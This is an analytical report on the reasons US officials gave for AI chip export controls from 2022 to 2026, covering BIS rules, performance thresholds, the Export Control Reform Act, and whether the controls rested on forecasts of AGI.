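# AGI timelines in the official reasons for US AI chip export controls, 2022–2026

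## What are the US chip controls, and how can a reader tell whether one rests on a forecast about AI?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and of the machines that make them, chiefly to keep both out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the restrictions as amendments to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and enforces them. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). In January 2025 BIS issued the diffusion rule, which extended the controls to most of the world and, for the first time, to some model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

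Officials have defended the controls partly with an old argument about weapons, that American firms should not supply the advanced chips that China's armed forces and security services use. They have also argued that AI is improving so fast that a lead over the next few years may have lasting effects. An official can make both arguments in one speech, but they depend on different facts, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the controls work.

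### Licenses, chips and thresholds

BIS keeps a list of goods, software and technology, each entry with a short code. An exporter must apply for a license to ship a listed item to any country for which BIS requires one. How often BIS grants licenses depends largely on the standard of review. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse by default, and the applicant has to show why the sale deserves an exception. Under a presumption of approval they approve by default, and under case-by-case review they have no default.

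BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) applied a presumption of denial to chips bound for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS presumed approval for the rule's other destinations unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country, so a Chinese company could not get easier terms by opening a subsidiary abroad.

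A change in the standard for reviewing license applications can matter as much as a new ban. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a license, and the rule's conditions capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States.

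The main chip controls are in two list entries. Entry 3A090 covers chips, and entry 4A090 covers the computers and assemblies that contain them, so buyers can't avoid the chip control by buying a finished server. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, the main chip threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is also covered if its performance density, roughly its TPP divided by its area in square millimeters, reaches 5.92. This second test catches small, dense chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. In December 2024, BIS added a paragraph for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor.

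TPP is the regulators' measure of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula in words, which comes to this:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, so the formula counts it as two operations. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI models, can do about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers. That makes 1,979 trillion operations a second, and multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the threshold. The formula includes bit length because chips do fewer operations per second on longer numbers. A chip that runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP at both lengths.

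BIS can also add up TPP across chips, which lets it regulate whole data centers. The November 2026 rule requires a license to supply a data center that gives companies from Macau or the embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review calculates that this equals 758 H100s.

These calculations don't use any forecast about AI. An official worried about radar processing and one who expected human-level AI within five years could both sign a rule with a threshold of 4,800. To tell whether a rule rests on a forecast, a reader has to look at what officials wrote and said.

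### How the controls reach chips made abroad

Nvidia designs the H100 in the United States, but a Taiwanese company makes it in Taiwan, so a finished chip could go from there to China without entering the United States. BIS controls such shipments through a foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with US technology. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, outlines the steps in its summary of the October 2022 version.

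The shipper in Taiwan needs a US license if three conditions hold. First, the chip must reach the performance thresholds in 3A090. Second, it must be the direct product of certain listed US technology or software, or come from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major piece of equipment that is. Third, the shipper must know that the chip is going to China. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it from someone deliberately avoiding the facts.

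In practice the condition on manufacturing excludes very few chips. Cleary Gottlieb reports that BIS, in its December 2024 rule, told companies to presume that any integrated circuit had passed through at least one qualifying American tool. The destinations covered changed over time. The 2022 rule for advanced computing chips applied to China, the 2023 rule added further groups of countries that raise security concerns, and the January 2025 rule made the scope worldwide. The November 2026 rule kept that worldwide scope but removed most of the diffusion rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

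### The rules in order

| Date | Federal Register citation | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 87 FR 62186 | First controls on advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China |
| October 2023 | 88 FR 73458 (chips); 88 FR 73424 (equipment) | Simpler chip thresholds, more countries |
| December 2024 | 89 FR 96790 | High-bandwidth memory, more equipment, new foreign direct product rules |
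| January 2025 | 90 FR 4544 | Diffusion rule: worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, country allocations in TPP, closed model weights |
| May 2025 | None (an announcement) | BIS will not enforce the diffusion rule |
| January 2026 | 91 FR 1684 | Case-by-case review of certain chips for China and Macau |
| November 2026 | Volume 91, document 2026-23529 | Remote access through foreign data centers, licenses for several more countries, formal end of the diffusion rule |

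The main parts of the diffusion rule never bound exporters. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave companies 120 days from publication to comply, a period that ended in mid-May 2025, the month of the announcement. The text remained in the regulations for the next year and a half, and exporters were unsure which parts still applied.

Apart from the January 2026 change, BIS issued the rules in the table as interim final rules, which take effect first and collect public comments afterwards. When companies complained about this, BIS replied in its 2023 chip rule that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment and parts. This argument for urgency is about purchasing and would apply to almost any good a government was about to restrict. It includes no forecast of how fast AI will improve.

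### Five types of reason

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches or beats people at almost any cognitive task. Transformative AI is a looser term for AI powerful enough to change the economy or the military balance on a very large scale. A system that could break into most of the world's computer networks might qualify even if it were too poor at other tasks to count as AGI. An AI timeline is a claim about when either will arrive, such as a date, a probability of arrival by some year, or a statement that it is close.

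The official reasons for the controls fall into five types, ranging from no forecast about AI to an explicit one. The sentences below are invented examples, each written to show one type in its pure form.

1. Present military or surveillance use. "The Chinese military is using these chips to process radar signals and plan strikes."
2. General technological leadership. "Our security depends on staying ahead in the industries that matter most."
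3. Continuing rapid AI progress, with no date. "These models improve every few months, so we will have to keep revisiting the limits."
4. A dated window, or a lead measured in months or years. "We are eighteen months ahead, and the next three years will decide who leads in AI."
5. AGI or transformative AI named as near. "Machines that outthink our best scientists may exist before the decade is out, and China must not have them first."

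Few real sentences are this clear-cut. One in BIS's 2024 press release *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* comes close to the first type. It lists uses of advanced AI in military planning and logistics, electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence, and the surveillance of citizens. BIS wrote that AI "can be" put to these uses, which is weaker than evidence that the Chinese military is doing so on restricted chips. But none of the listed uses requires AI to improve beyond what it could already do at the time.

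The distinction between forecasts of progress without dates and forecasts of a decisive period is the hardest to draw, and it matters most for the question of AI timelines. The claim that AI is advancing quickly is compatible with AGI in 2030, in 2060, or never. Saying that the next three years are decisive is a claim about timing, but even that need not involve AGI, since a government might want a two-year lead to build better drones. A useful test is to ignore whatever a passage claims about the future and ask whether the rest would still justify the rule. If it would, the rule doesn't rest on the forecast, though the forecast may support it.

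A rule's vocabulary is a poor guide to whether it rests on a forecast about AI. In a press release about the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) called advanced AI chips "super intelligence (SI) chips". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes an exemption in the same rule for "SI tools" that rank and suggest products to shoppers. Because BIS also applied the term to shopping software, the term alone is not a prediction about superhuman machines and does not count as the fifth type.

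### Why the type of reason matters

A military-use argument does not depend on how fast AI progresses. If a chip helps to jam a radar today, it will do so whether AGI arrives in 2028 or never. The argument can be challenged in other ways, for example over how much of the Chinese military's work needs chips above the threshold, or whether that need justifies refusing sales to every company in China. A slowdown in AI research would not settle either question.

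A window argument is more fragile because at least two things must go right. The controls must create a lead, and AI that changes the military balance must arrive before that lead ends. Suppose, for illustration, that the controls keep Chinese developers two years behind American ones for five years, after which Chinese factories make equally good chips. If the AI arrives in the third year, the United States has it alone for two years. If it arrives in the tenth year, the lead is already gone, and the controls have meanwhile removed Chinese chipmakers' strongest foreign competitor from their home market.

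The second requirement is that the US can keep its lead. National Law Review reports that as BIS tightened controls on sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of importers of American AI chips, and data centers in the region rented computing power to Chinese firms. This leakage only partly weakens the military argument, since keeping any chip from a weapons laboratory still has some value. It can defeat a window argument entirely, because a rival that rents enough computing power to keep pace is no longer behind.

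### What a stated reason can prove

The reasons officials give in public may match their motives for acting, but the documents, which were written for different readers, record only the reasons.

BIS explains each rule in a preamble, which it writes for exporters, their lawyers and possibly a judge, with the purposes that ECRA recognizes in mind. The preamble also leaves things out. When a commenter on the 2022 rule asked BIS to publish its policy justifications for chip controls, or at least to show them to its technical advisory committees, BIS answered that it shares background and policy goals with those committees, particularly in closed sessions. So if a preamble doesn't mention AGI, that is only weak evidence that nobody at BIS was thinking about it.

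Speeches are more likely to exaggerate how close the danger is, because an official who wants allies to adopt similar controls, or Congress to pay for enforcement, has some incentive to do so. Officials can speak more freely in memoirs and interviews after leaving office, so these are probably the best source for what they privately expected. But by then they know how AI developed, and few people remember being slow to anticipate it.

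Sometimes it is even unclear whose reasons a document gives. In its press release on the November 2026 rule, BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, wrote the rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets this as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it.

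Officials also reinterpret their predecessors' rules. In November 2026 BIS wrote that its 2023 controls had always covered chips in a foreign data center used mainly by a Chinese company, even if the company never bought or received them. But WilmerHale points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to the EAR, and Morrison Foerster calls the new claims about past arrangements contestable. An agency's later accounts of its rules deserve caution, whether they describe what a rule covered or why the agency made it.

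## What does US export law let officials give as reasons?

Many of the purposes that ECRA recognizes concern weapons and armed forces, which may explain why the official reasons for the chip controls often do too. If ECRA allowed only reasons of this kind, the absence of AGI from a preamble would be even weaker evidence of what its drafters expected from AI. The text of the statute partly supports this explanation, but less than its military vocabulary suggests.

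### The purposes Congress listed

ECRA opens with a statement of policy (50 U.S.C. § 4811). Its first paragraph lets the government use export controls only after fully considering their effect on the US economy, and only as far as necessary for three aims. These are to restrict items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of US national security; to further US foreign policy "significantly"; and to fulfill declared international obligations. The military phrase dates from the Cold War. The Export Administration Act of 1979, as reproduced by Justia, contains nearly the same words.

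The second paragraph lists more specific purposes. Officials may control items for use in weapons proliferation, terrorism, military programs that pose a threat, or attacks on critical infrastructure. They may also use controls to preserve the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States, to strengthen its defense industry, or to carry out its foreign policy, which includes protecting human rights.

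Under the third paragraph, national security requires US leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. BIS can cite this to support a chip rule with the second type of reason, general technological leadership. But the paragraph also ties that leadership to the competitiveness of American companies in world markets, and it requires officials to keep evaluating whether their controls are damaging it. Congress seems to have been worried here mainly about the harm that export controls do at home, so an American chipmaker that has lost its Chinese customers can cite the paragraph against the same rule.

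Another clause, in section 4812, is closer to the idea of holding a rival back. It directs the president to protect US technological advances by prohibiting unauthorized technology transfers, particularly to countries that may pose a significant threat. But ECRA defines technology as the information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so the clause fits chip designs better than finished chips.

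### What BIS has to weigh

Besides the effect on the economy, drafters have to consider whether a control will work. The policy statement warns that unilateral US controls are generally less effective when foreign suppliers widely sell the same items, and it says officials should limit such controls to protecting "specific" security and foreign policy interests.

To address this concern, Section 4813 requires Commerce to have a process for assessing whether a foreign product is comparable in quality and available in large enough quantities to defeat the control. BIS's Foreign Technology Analysis Division does this work. *Emerging Technology and Foreign Technology Analysis*, by BIS officials Gonzalez and Koren, describes the division and the office that looks for emerging technologies. Licensing officers must also refuse an export that would significantly harm the US defense industrial base,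 for instance by making it harder to get an item that the Defense Department is likely to buy.

Legal scholars disagree about how much these conditions restrain BIS. Cremean (2026), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that ECRA's economic focus both expands and limits the existing law, and that courts will uphold agency decisions on exports. *Out of Control*, a 2026 comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, puts more weight on the limits, arguing that ECRA is "not a blank check" because unilateral controls must be narrow and balance security against US economic interests.

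The comment mainly criticizes rules that bar sales of almost any product, even old laptops and robot vacuum cleaners, to companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign parties. This criticism applies less to the chip controls because they cover particular products above particular performance thresholds. But the demand for a "specific" interest still matters to anyone who wants to cite a forecast. A prediction that AI will soon help China's navy find US submarines would meet that demand, but a prediction that AI will soon change everything would not.

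### The reason for control: regional stability

Each entry on BIS's control list has at least one formal "reason for control", and BIS notes that many items have more than one. These reasons are categories, such as national security, missile technology, nuclear nonproliferation and regional stability, rather than arguments for the control. The choice of category affects which countries exporters need a license to ship to and how officials judge applications.

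BIS (2022) put advanced chips for China, and the computers that contain them, in the regional stability category of export controls. This is formally a foreign policy control, which BIS maintains "in support of U.S. foreign policy", according to the current regulation (eCFR, *Regional stability*). Officials had earlier applied the category to navigation equipment such as gyroscopes, asking whether a sale would upset the military balance in some part of the world. The law firm Steptoe (2022) called it "quite unusual" for the regulations to require a license for a single country, as the 2022 rule did.

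National security was the obvious alternative, but its licensing test fit AI chips poorly. Under a 2019 version of that test on the legal site LegalFix, BIS generally approved sales to China for civilian use and presumed denial only for items that would make a direct and significant contribution to Chinese military capabilities. A chip that trains a retailer's recommendation model can also train a targeting system, and the seller often can't know how the buyer will use it.

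Under its regional stability controls, BIS wrote a new policy of presuming denial for most applications because of the *risk* that buyers would use the chips against US national security or foreign policy interests, including human rights. An official applying this standard doesn't have to show a military contribution or a use that exists today, so it would have covered fears about the AI systems of 2030 as readily as fears about radar.

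### Section 1758 and the claim of urgency

ECRA has one procedure written for future technologies. Section 1758 of the 2018 defense act, now section 4817 of Title 50, covers "emerging and foundational technologies". According to the law firm Akin Gump's alert *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls*, bills from late 2017 would have let the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States also review some American investments abroad. Congress dropped that idea and instead told the export control agencies to identify the sensitive technologies through a regular process with public comment.

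The procedure, as it stands in the U.S. Code (2021), works in several steps:

1. Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify technologies that are essential to national security and that certain existing lists do not already cover.
2. In doing so, they take into account how the technology is developing in foreign countries, what controls may do to its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread.
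3. They give public notice and take comments.
4. Commerce sets controls, which must at least include a license requirement for countries under a US arms embargo.
5. The State Department proposes the technology to the relevant international control regimes. If a regime has not listed it after three years, the responsible agency may decide whether security concerns justify a unilateral control.

The second step resembles the foreign availability test, in which officials ask whether buyers can already get a comparable product elsewhere in quantity. Section 1758 also requires officials to consider technology that other countries are still developing, and how controls would affect American research as well as sales.

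Section 1758 is also where Congress most plainly asked officials to look ahead, so ECRA offered them no better basis for arguing from AI systems that did not exist yet. The section directs an advisory committee to identify technologies that may develop over the next 5 or 10 years. In a 2020 notice, BIS wrote that a foundational technology may warrant stricter controls if "a present or potential application or capability" of it threatens national security. In 2018, Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* advised companies working on AI and advanced computing to start preparing comments.

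BIS didn't issue the October 2022 rule under section 1758, a process that would have included a notice and comment period. In the preamble, it gave the reason as "the urgent need for this rule to counter China's actions." That sentence appears in the part on chipmaking equipment, although its wording refers to the rule as a whole.

BIS had reason to think the Section 1758 process was slow. Its first notice on emerging technologies, from November 2018, was still pending when it asked for comments on foundational technologies in August 2020, according to Crowell's law firm alert *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Launches the "Foundational Technologies" Advance Notice* (2020). Section 1758 allows interim controls, but only on technology that the agencies have already identified, and identifying it requires a comment period.

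BIS based its claim of urgency on China's conduct. The same passage cites the country's "demonstrated intent and ability" to use the equipment in ways that worried the United States, and it doesn't claim that AI was about to reach some critical level. An official who believed that it was would have had reason to hurry, but so would one who worried about the stockpiling that BIS cited in 2023. Skipping section 1758 also meant that BIS didn't have to weigh the effect on US development through that process before it acted. BIS acknowledged only the need for speed, and the preamble alone can't show whether avoiding that step also mattered.

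### No ordinary review

Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) when they make a rule. They propose it, take comments and respond to the important ones, and anyone the rule harms can usually sue. A court can then set the rule aside if it is unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious", a test that the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* describes. To pass this test, the agency has to show that it looked at the relevant evidence and explain how that evidence led to its decision.

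ECRA exempts functions under the statute from the APA's rulemaking and judicial review provisions, with two narrow exceptions (50 U.S.C. § 4821). In the preamble to its October 2022 rule, BIS cited that exemption and said the rule was also exempt because it involved a military or foreign affairs function. For the same reason, it treated the rule as outside the executive order that governs "significant" regulations. It also prepared no analysis of the effect on small businesses. It estimated that the rule would lead to about 1,700 additional license applications a year.

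Two appeals court rulings leave little room for judicial review. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Congress had made Commerce's functions under ECRA in effect unreviewable. The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022) still allowed claims that an agency acted entirely beyond its powers. A challenger must show that the agency violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition, and the error must be so extreme that it almost amounts to a lack of jurisdiction. The judges added that courts should not "flyspeck" the agency's factual findings or explanation in such a case. The opinion came out in July 2022, less than three months before the chip rule.

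So BIS could expect that no judge would review whether the evidence in its preamble justified the rule. This probably lowers the quality of stated reasons, because an agency that will never have to defend them in court has less incentive to supply evidence. Moloney (2025), writing about the Entity List, argues that BIS relies heavily on the broad term "national security", that the term's scope keeps expanding without clear justification, and that the listings often lack transparency.

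But the exemption makes forecasts easier to include. In an ordinary rulemaking, such as one on power plant emissions, a cautious lawyer might delete a prediction about AGI because opponents would attack it with contrary expert opinion. BIS's lawyers had much less reason to worry about such attacks on a chip rule.

ECRA requires the president to notify one committee in each house of Congress before amending the EAR and to explain the "intent and rationale", so lawmakers may get reasons that the public preamble lacks. A 2020 BIS rule, which Visual Compliance's *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020) quotes, lets the agency show classified information to a court in private. Lawsuits over government records may also reveal some internal reasons. WorldECR (2025) reports that in one such case, over memoranda Commerce had withheld, the judge cited ECRA's commitment to a "transparent,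 predictable, and timely" system but ruled for neither side because he couldn't tell whether ECRA's confidentiality clause covered the documents.

### Does the statute push drafters towards military wording?

The best evidence for this claim is in the October 2022 rule's less famous control on what Americans themselves may do. BIS required US citizens and companies to get a license before supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China, even when the items they supplied were not subject to the EAR. For this kind of control, Congress had listed specific activities rather than giving BIS a general purpose like "foreign policy." Section 4812 required the president to control US persons' activities relating to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, certain related plants and projects, and foreign military intelligence services.

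BIS kept its justification close to that list. It wrote that faster chips are critical for modeling nuclear explosions and simulating missiles, and that the control was therefore "necessary and consistent with" ECRA. A general forecast about AI would have been a weaker justification, because AGI isn't on the list. In December 2022 Congress widened the last item to cover foreign "military, security, or intelligence services", so the requirement is somewhat looser today.

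Since the *Esquel* case, Commerce can probably add companies to the Entity List for reasons unrelated to military power. ECRA tells Commerce to list foreign parties that threaten the United States under the policy clause on weapons, terrorism, military programs and infrastructure. Changji Esquel, which ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, argued that Commerce therefore could not list it for using forced labor, a human rights reason. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because the policy statement elsewhere includes protecting human rights as a purpose, and a catch-all provision lets Commerce take any other action needed to carry out the statute. The court was deciding only whether the company was likely to win.

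The statute puts even less pressure on officials to cite military uses for the chip controls themselves, because BIS had chosen a foreign policy category and needed only a foreign policy reason. BIS still gave military examples, along with surveillance of Chinese citizens, so the statute can't fully explain that choice. Trade law may be part of the reason. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade prohibits most export restrictions but makes an exception for a country's "essential security interests". *Out of Control* describes a World Trade Organization ruling that governments must invoke this exception in good faith and may not relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest. China has challenged the US controls under these rules, and a lawyer expecting that challenge would prefer to cite missiles rather than economic productivity.

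Consultation between agencies may also influence the official reasons. Under ECRA, Commerce consults the State, Defense and Energy departments, and officials from all four could probably agree more easily that China uses supercomputers to design weapons than on a date for AGI. This is a guess about how drafting works, and nothing in the statute confirms it or rules it out.

### Could BIS lawfully have cited AGI?

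Several clauses of the policy statement would support a reason based on AI that does not exist yet. The right-hand column uses the five types of reason.

| Clause of section 4811 | What Congress wrote | Reasons it could support |
|---|---|---|
| (1)(A) | Items that would contribute significantly to another country's "military potential" | Type 1, and types 4 and 5 if officials link the expected AI to military power |
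| (1)(B) and (2)(D) | Foreign policy, including human rights | Surveillance under type 1, and potentially any other type |
| (2)(A)(iv) | Military programs that "could pose a threat" | Types 1, 4 and 5 |
| (2)(A)(v) | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Type 1, and type 5 if officials expect AI that attacks computer networks |
| (2)(B) | Qualitative military superiority | Type 1, and type 4 as a military lead measured in time |
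| (2)(G) | Core technologies "capable of being used" to pose a serious threat | Types 3, 4 and 5 |
| (3) | Leadership in science and technology | Type 2, with the duty to avoid harming US companies |
| (8) | Flexibility to address "new threats in the future" | Type 3, as a reason for revising thresholds |

Suppose a drafter had written, "Within five years, developers may train AI systems that can break into most of the world's computer networks, and chips above this threshold would let China's military build them." The sentence names a specific threat to infrastructure and a contribution to military potential. None of these clauses requires the dangerous capability to exist when BIS issues the rule, since "potential" and "could" can refer to the future. *Esquel* suggests that a challenger would have needed a clear prohibition on such a reason, which the policy statement does not contain.

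A forecast of economic transformation alone would have been harder to fit into the law. If the drafter had instead written that AGI would make China's economy grow several times faster, BIS could have called this a threat to US foreign policy, or argued that a richer country can afford a larger army. Either argument would have made it hard to justify the control as necessary and specific. Critics would also have pointed out that the forecast makes the leadership paragraph harder to satisfy, since losing the Chinese market costs American chipmakers most when demand for AI chips is about to rise sharply.

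In the October 2022 preamble, BIS also cited a dated forecast about something other than AGI, quoting a US intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. That forecast was much easier to support than a date for AGI would have been, because it came from a published intelligence report and concerned weapons that already existed in smaller numbers. But BIS evidently saw no legal obstacle to including a prediction in its reasons.

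## What reasons did officials give in October 2022?

BIS made no comparable prediction about AI when it issued its first chip controls on October 7, 2022. In the preamble, it justified them by citing what China's armed forces and police were already doing with advanced computers. Officials who spoke about the policy that autumn also argued that the United States should stay as far ahead as it could in certain technologies.

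### The uses BIS named

In the preamble, BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing systems to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. It said China was also using them to improve autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence (collecting and interpreting an opponent's transmissions) and cognitive electronic warfare, in which equipment adapts its jamming to the signals it detects. According to BIS, Chinese weapons designers were running calculations for nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other advanced missiles, and China was using AI surveillance tools to track citizens "without regard for basic human rights."

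Of these uses, BIS published the most evidence on supercomputers. In 2015 it had found that China's National University of Defense Technology used American processors to build two, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, and that they probably served work on nuclear explosives. In the 2022 rule BIS tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List and explained why 16 of them had been listed. Four had ties to supercomputers of this kind, five to military users and exascale computing (machines that do a billion billion operations a second), and seven to China's military modernization or weapons programs. BIS gave no individual reasons in the rule for the other twelve, which include the facial recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

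BIS gave no example and cited no source for the use of AI in command, logistics and electronic warfare. It may have had classified evidence. Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran BIS, said later that month that his senior staff held the highest clearances and his analysts worked with the intelligence agencies. His remarks are in *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), the transcript of an event at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

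### Military-civil fusion

These uses explain why BIS would refuse chips to a weapons laboratory. To justify refusing them to almost any buyer in China, BIS relied on military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's strategy of removing the barriers that separate civilian research and business from the military and defense industry.

BIS usually restricts sales to dangerous customers by naming the customer or the use, and an exporter needs a license if it knows that a sale involves either. But under military-civil fusion, a university or a cloud company may pass on a chip, or the results of calculations done on it, without the American seller finding out. BIS made this point most directly about Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips. It wrote that fusion weakened the existing controls by making it harder to tell which items were for restricted uses. It therefore required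 a license even from people who could not determine the end use.

Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary who signed the rule, applied the same reasoning to license applications at a public briefing on October 13. She said that officials would consider an item's non-commercial uses and the risk of its diversion to the military (*Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, 2022). She called this particularly important because of military-civil fusion. Estevez was also due to speak, according to BIS's *Procedures for Access to the Public Briefing on Additional Export Controls* (2022), but the text BIS published afterwards contains only Kendler's remarks.

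Military-civil fusion can justify a control that covers every buyer, but it doesn't help decide which products to control, because the same suspicion would apply to ordinary laptops, which Chinese officers presumably use too. BIS also didn't estimate how many commercial chips reached the military. The only precedent for diversion in the preamble involved chips designed by Chinese companies, and BIS cited it to justify requiring a license for chip technology leaving China.

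BIS had narrower tools and used one in the same rule. For many less powerful chips, it required a license only if the exporter knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer or a related use. It expected this end-use control to produce five additional license applications a year, and the controls on the most advanced chips and the computers containing them to produce 1,600. The difference gives only a rough idea of how much ordinary trade the chip control affected, since, as Estevez pointed out, companies don't bother to apply when they expect a refusal.

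### Which chips the rule caught

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its computing power, calculated in much the same way as TPP, had to be at least 4,800. BIS gave the example of a chip doing 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The chip also had to be able to exchange data with chips other than memory at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions.

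The second test picked out chips for data centers. Developers train a large AI model on hundreds or thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging partial results. If the links between them are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. A gaming graphics card may calculate very quickly, but it usually works alone and doesn't need a fast link, so the rule left gaming cards out.

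Nvidia's A100, a standard AI chip at the time, narrowly met both thresholds for control. According to Nvidia's specifications, it performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 4,992 on the first test, and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

BIS had already restricted exports of the A100 and similar chips. A question submitted for the October 13 briefing mentioned letters BIS had sent several weeks earlier requiring Nvidia and its competitor AMD to get licenses for sales to China. The questioner said the companies' public statements named the A100, the H100 and AMD's MI250 and MI250X. Kendler wouldn't comment on specific letters, but BIS's press release about the rule, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), described the agency's recent company-specific restrictions as covering chips "essential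 for highly capable artificial intelligence applications."

In China as elsewhere, the main customers for such chips were cloud and internet companies, which used them for tasks such as recommending videos, translating text and ranking search results. The military wording of the preamble doesn't by itself explain why BIS drew the line at these chips. Estevez said the chips that the rule targeted were used in sensors, radar, missile seekers and precision-guided weapons. A100s aren't used in missiles, because they draw hundreds of watts and are built for servers. His list better fits the other half of the rule, the controls on chipmaking equipment, which BIS meant to stop Chinese factories from making advanced chips of almost any kind.

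The way BIS measured computing power also suggests that it had AI in mind. Scientists who simulate nuclear explosions generally use 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors can build up over a long simulation. Neural networks can be trained with much shorter numbers. The A100 does only 9.7 trillion 64-bit operations a second, which gives about 620 when multiplied by the bit length, roughly an eighth of the threshold. The rule covered the chip because BIS told exporters to use whichever bit length gave the highest result. BIS set its supercomputer limit mainly in 64-bit operations, at 100 million billion a second, which suits weapons modelling much better.

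BIS seems to have set the chip threshold to cover hardware for AI. That is compatible with a military reason, since armies use AI too, but a military reason alone doesn't explain a control on commercial buyers. Officials might have believed that these buyers would share their chips with the military, or that China as a whole shouldn't have the best AI hardware. They might also have expected AI to become far more powerful soon.

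### What BIS wrote about AI's future

The preamble offers little support for that last explanation. BIS mentioned AI in one paragraph, and the only date there is 2030, the year by which China had announced that it intended to lead the world in AI. China could meet that goal whether or not AI had become superhuman, and BIS did not say how capable it expected AI to be by then.

BIS did not mention AGI or single out the most advanced AI models anywhere in the rule, including its long technical entries. It also did not claim that the United States had to win or keep a lead within a certain period. Its most forward-looking sentence about AI stated an aim of limiting China's ability to develop AI further for uses contrary to US security and foreign policy interests. BIS evidently expected Chinese AI to keep improving, as almost everyone did, but it did not say there how fast or how far.

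The date of the rule may explain some of this. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made large language models widely known, on November 30, 2022, almost eight weeks after the rule. An official who expected human-level AI soon would have had to explain an unfamiliar idea to exporters and foreign governments, who already knew about nuclear weapons and radar.

### Sullivan's open-ended lead

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, gave a different kind of reason on September 16, three weeks before the rule. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said the government had previously followed a "sliding scale" in export controls, under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said this no longer suited the strategic environment, and that the United States had to keep "as large of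 a lead as possible" because technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips were foundational.

The difference between the two policies grows with time. Suppose a new generation of American chips comes out every two years, with twice the performance of the last. Under a sliding scale, Chinese buyers could always get chips from two generations back, which have a quarter of the best chips' performance. If officials instead fixed the limit at the level of today's best chip, Chinese buyers could get a quarter of the best performance after four years, but only a sixteenth after eight. A fixed limit therefore produces a growing lead over any buyer who depends on imports, without further action by officials.

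This is the second type of reason, general technological leadership. Sullivan didn't say how many months or years ahead the United States should be, or when it would no longer need the lead. Someone who gives the fourth type of reason has to specify at least one of these. If an official says the United States must stay two years ahead until 2028, people can check in 2029 whether it did and whether the lead mattered, and American chipmakers can ask to sell to their Chinese customers again. Sullivan's policy has no such end point. His reasoning would also still apply if AI progress slowed, because he argued that chips matter to new industries and many kinds of military capability.

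Sullivan said that computing, biotechnology and clean energy technologies would be especially important "over the coming decade". Computing included chips, quantum systems and AI. He called all three fields "force multipliers" and leadership in each a national security imperative. Since he put AI beside batteries and gene editing, the decade seems more like an ordinary planning horizon than a deadline for decisive AI.

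Sullivan's other argument came from the war in Ukraine. He said allied controls had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could be more than a preventive tool, because they could also hurt an adversary and gradually weaken its forces on the battlefield. This reason is also military and doesn't depend on progress in AI.

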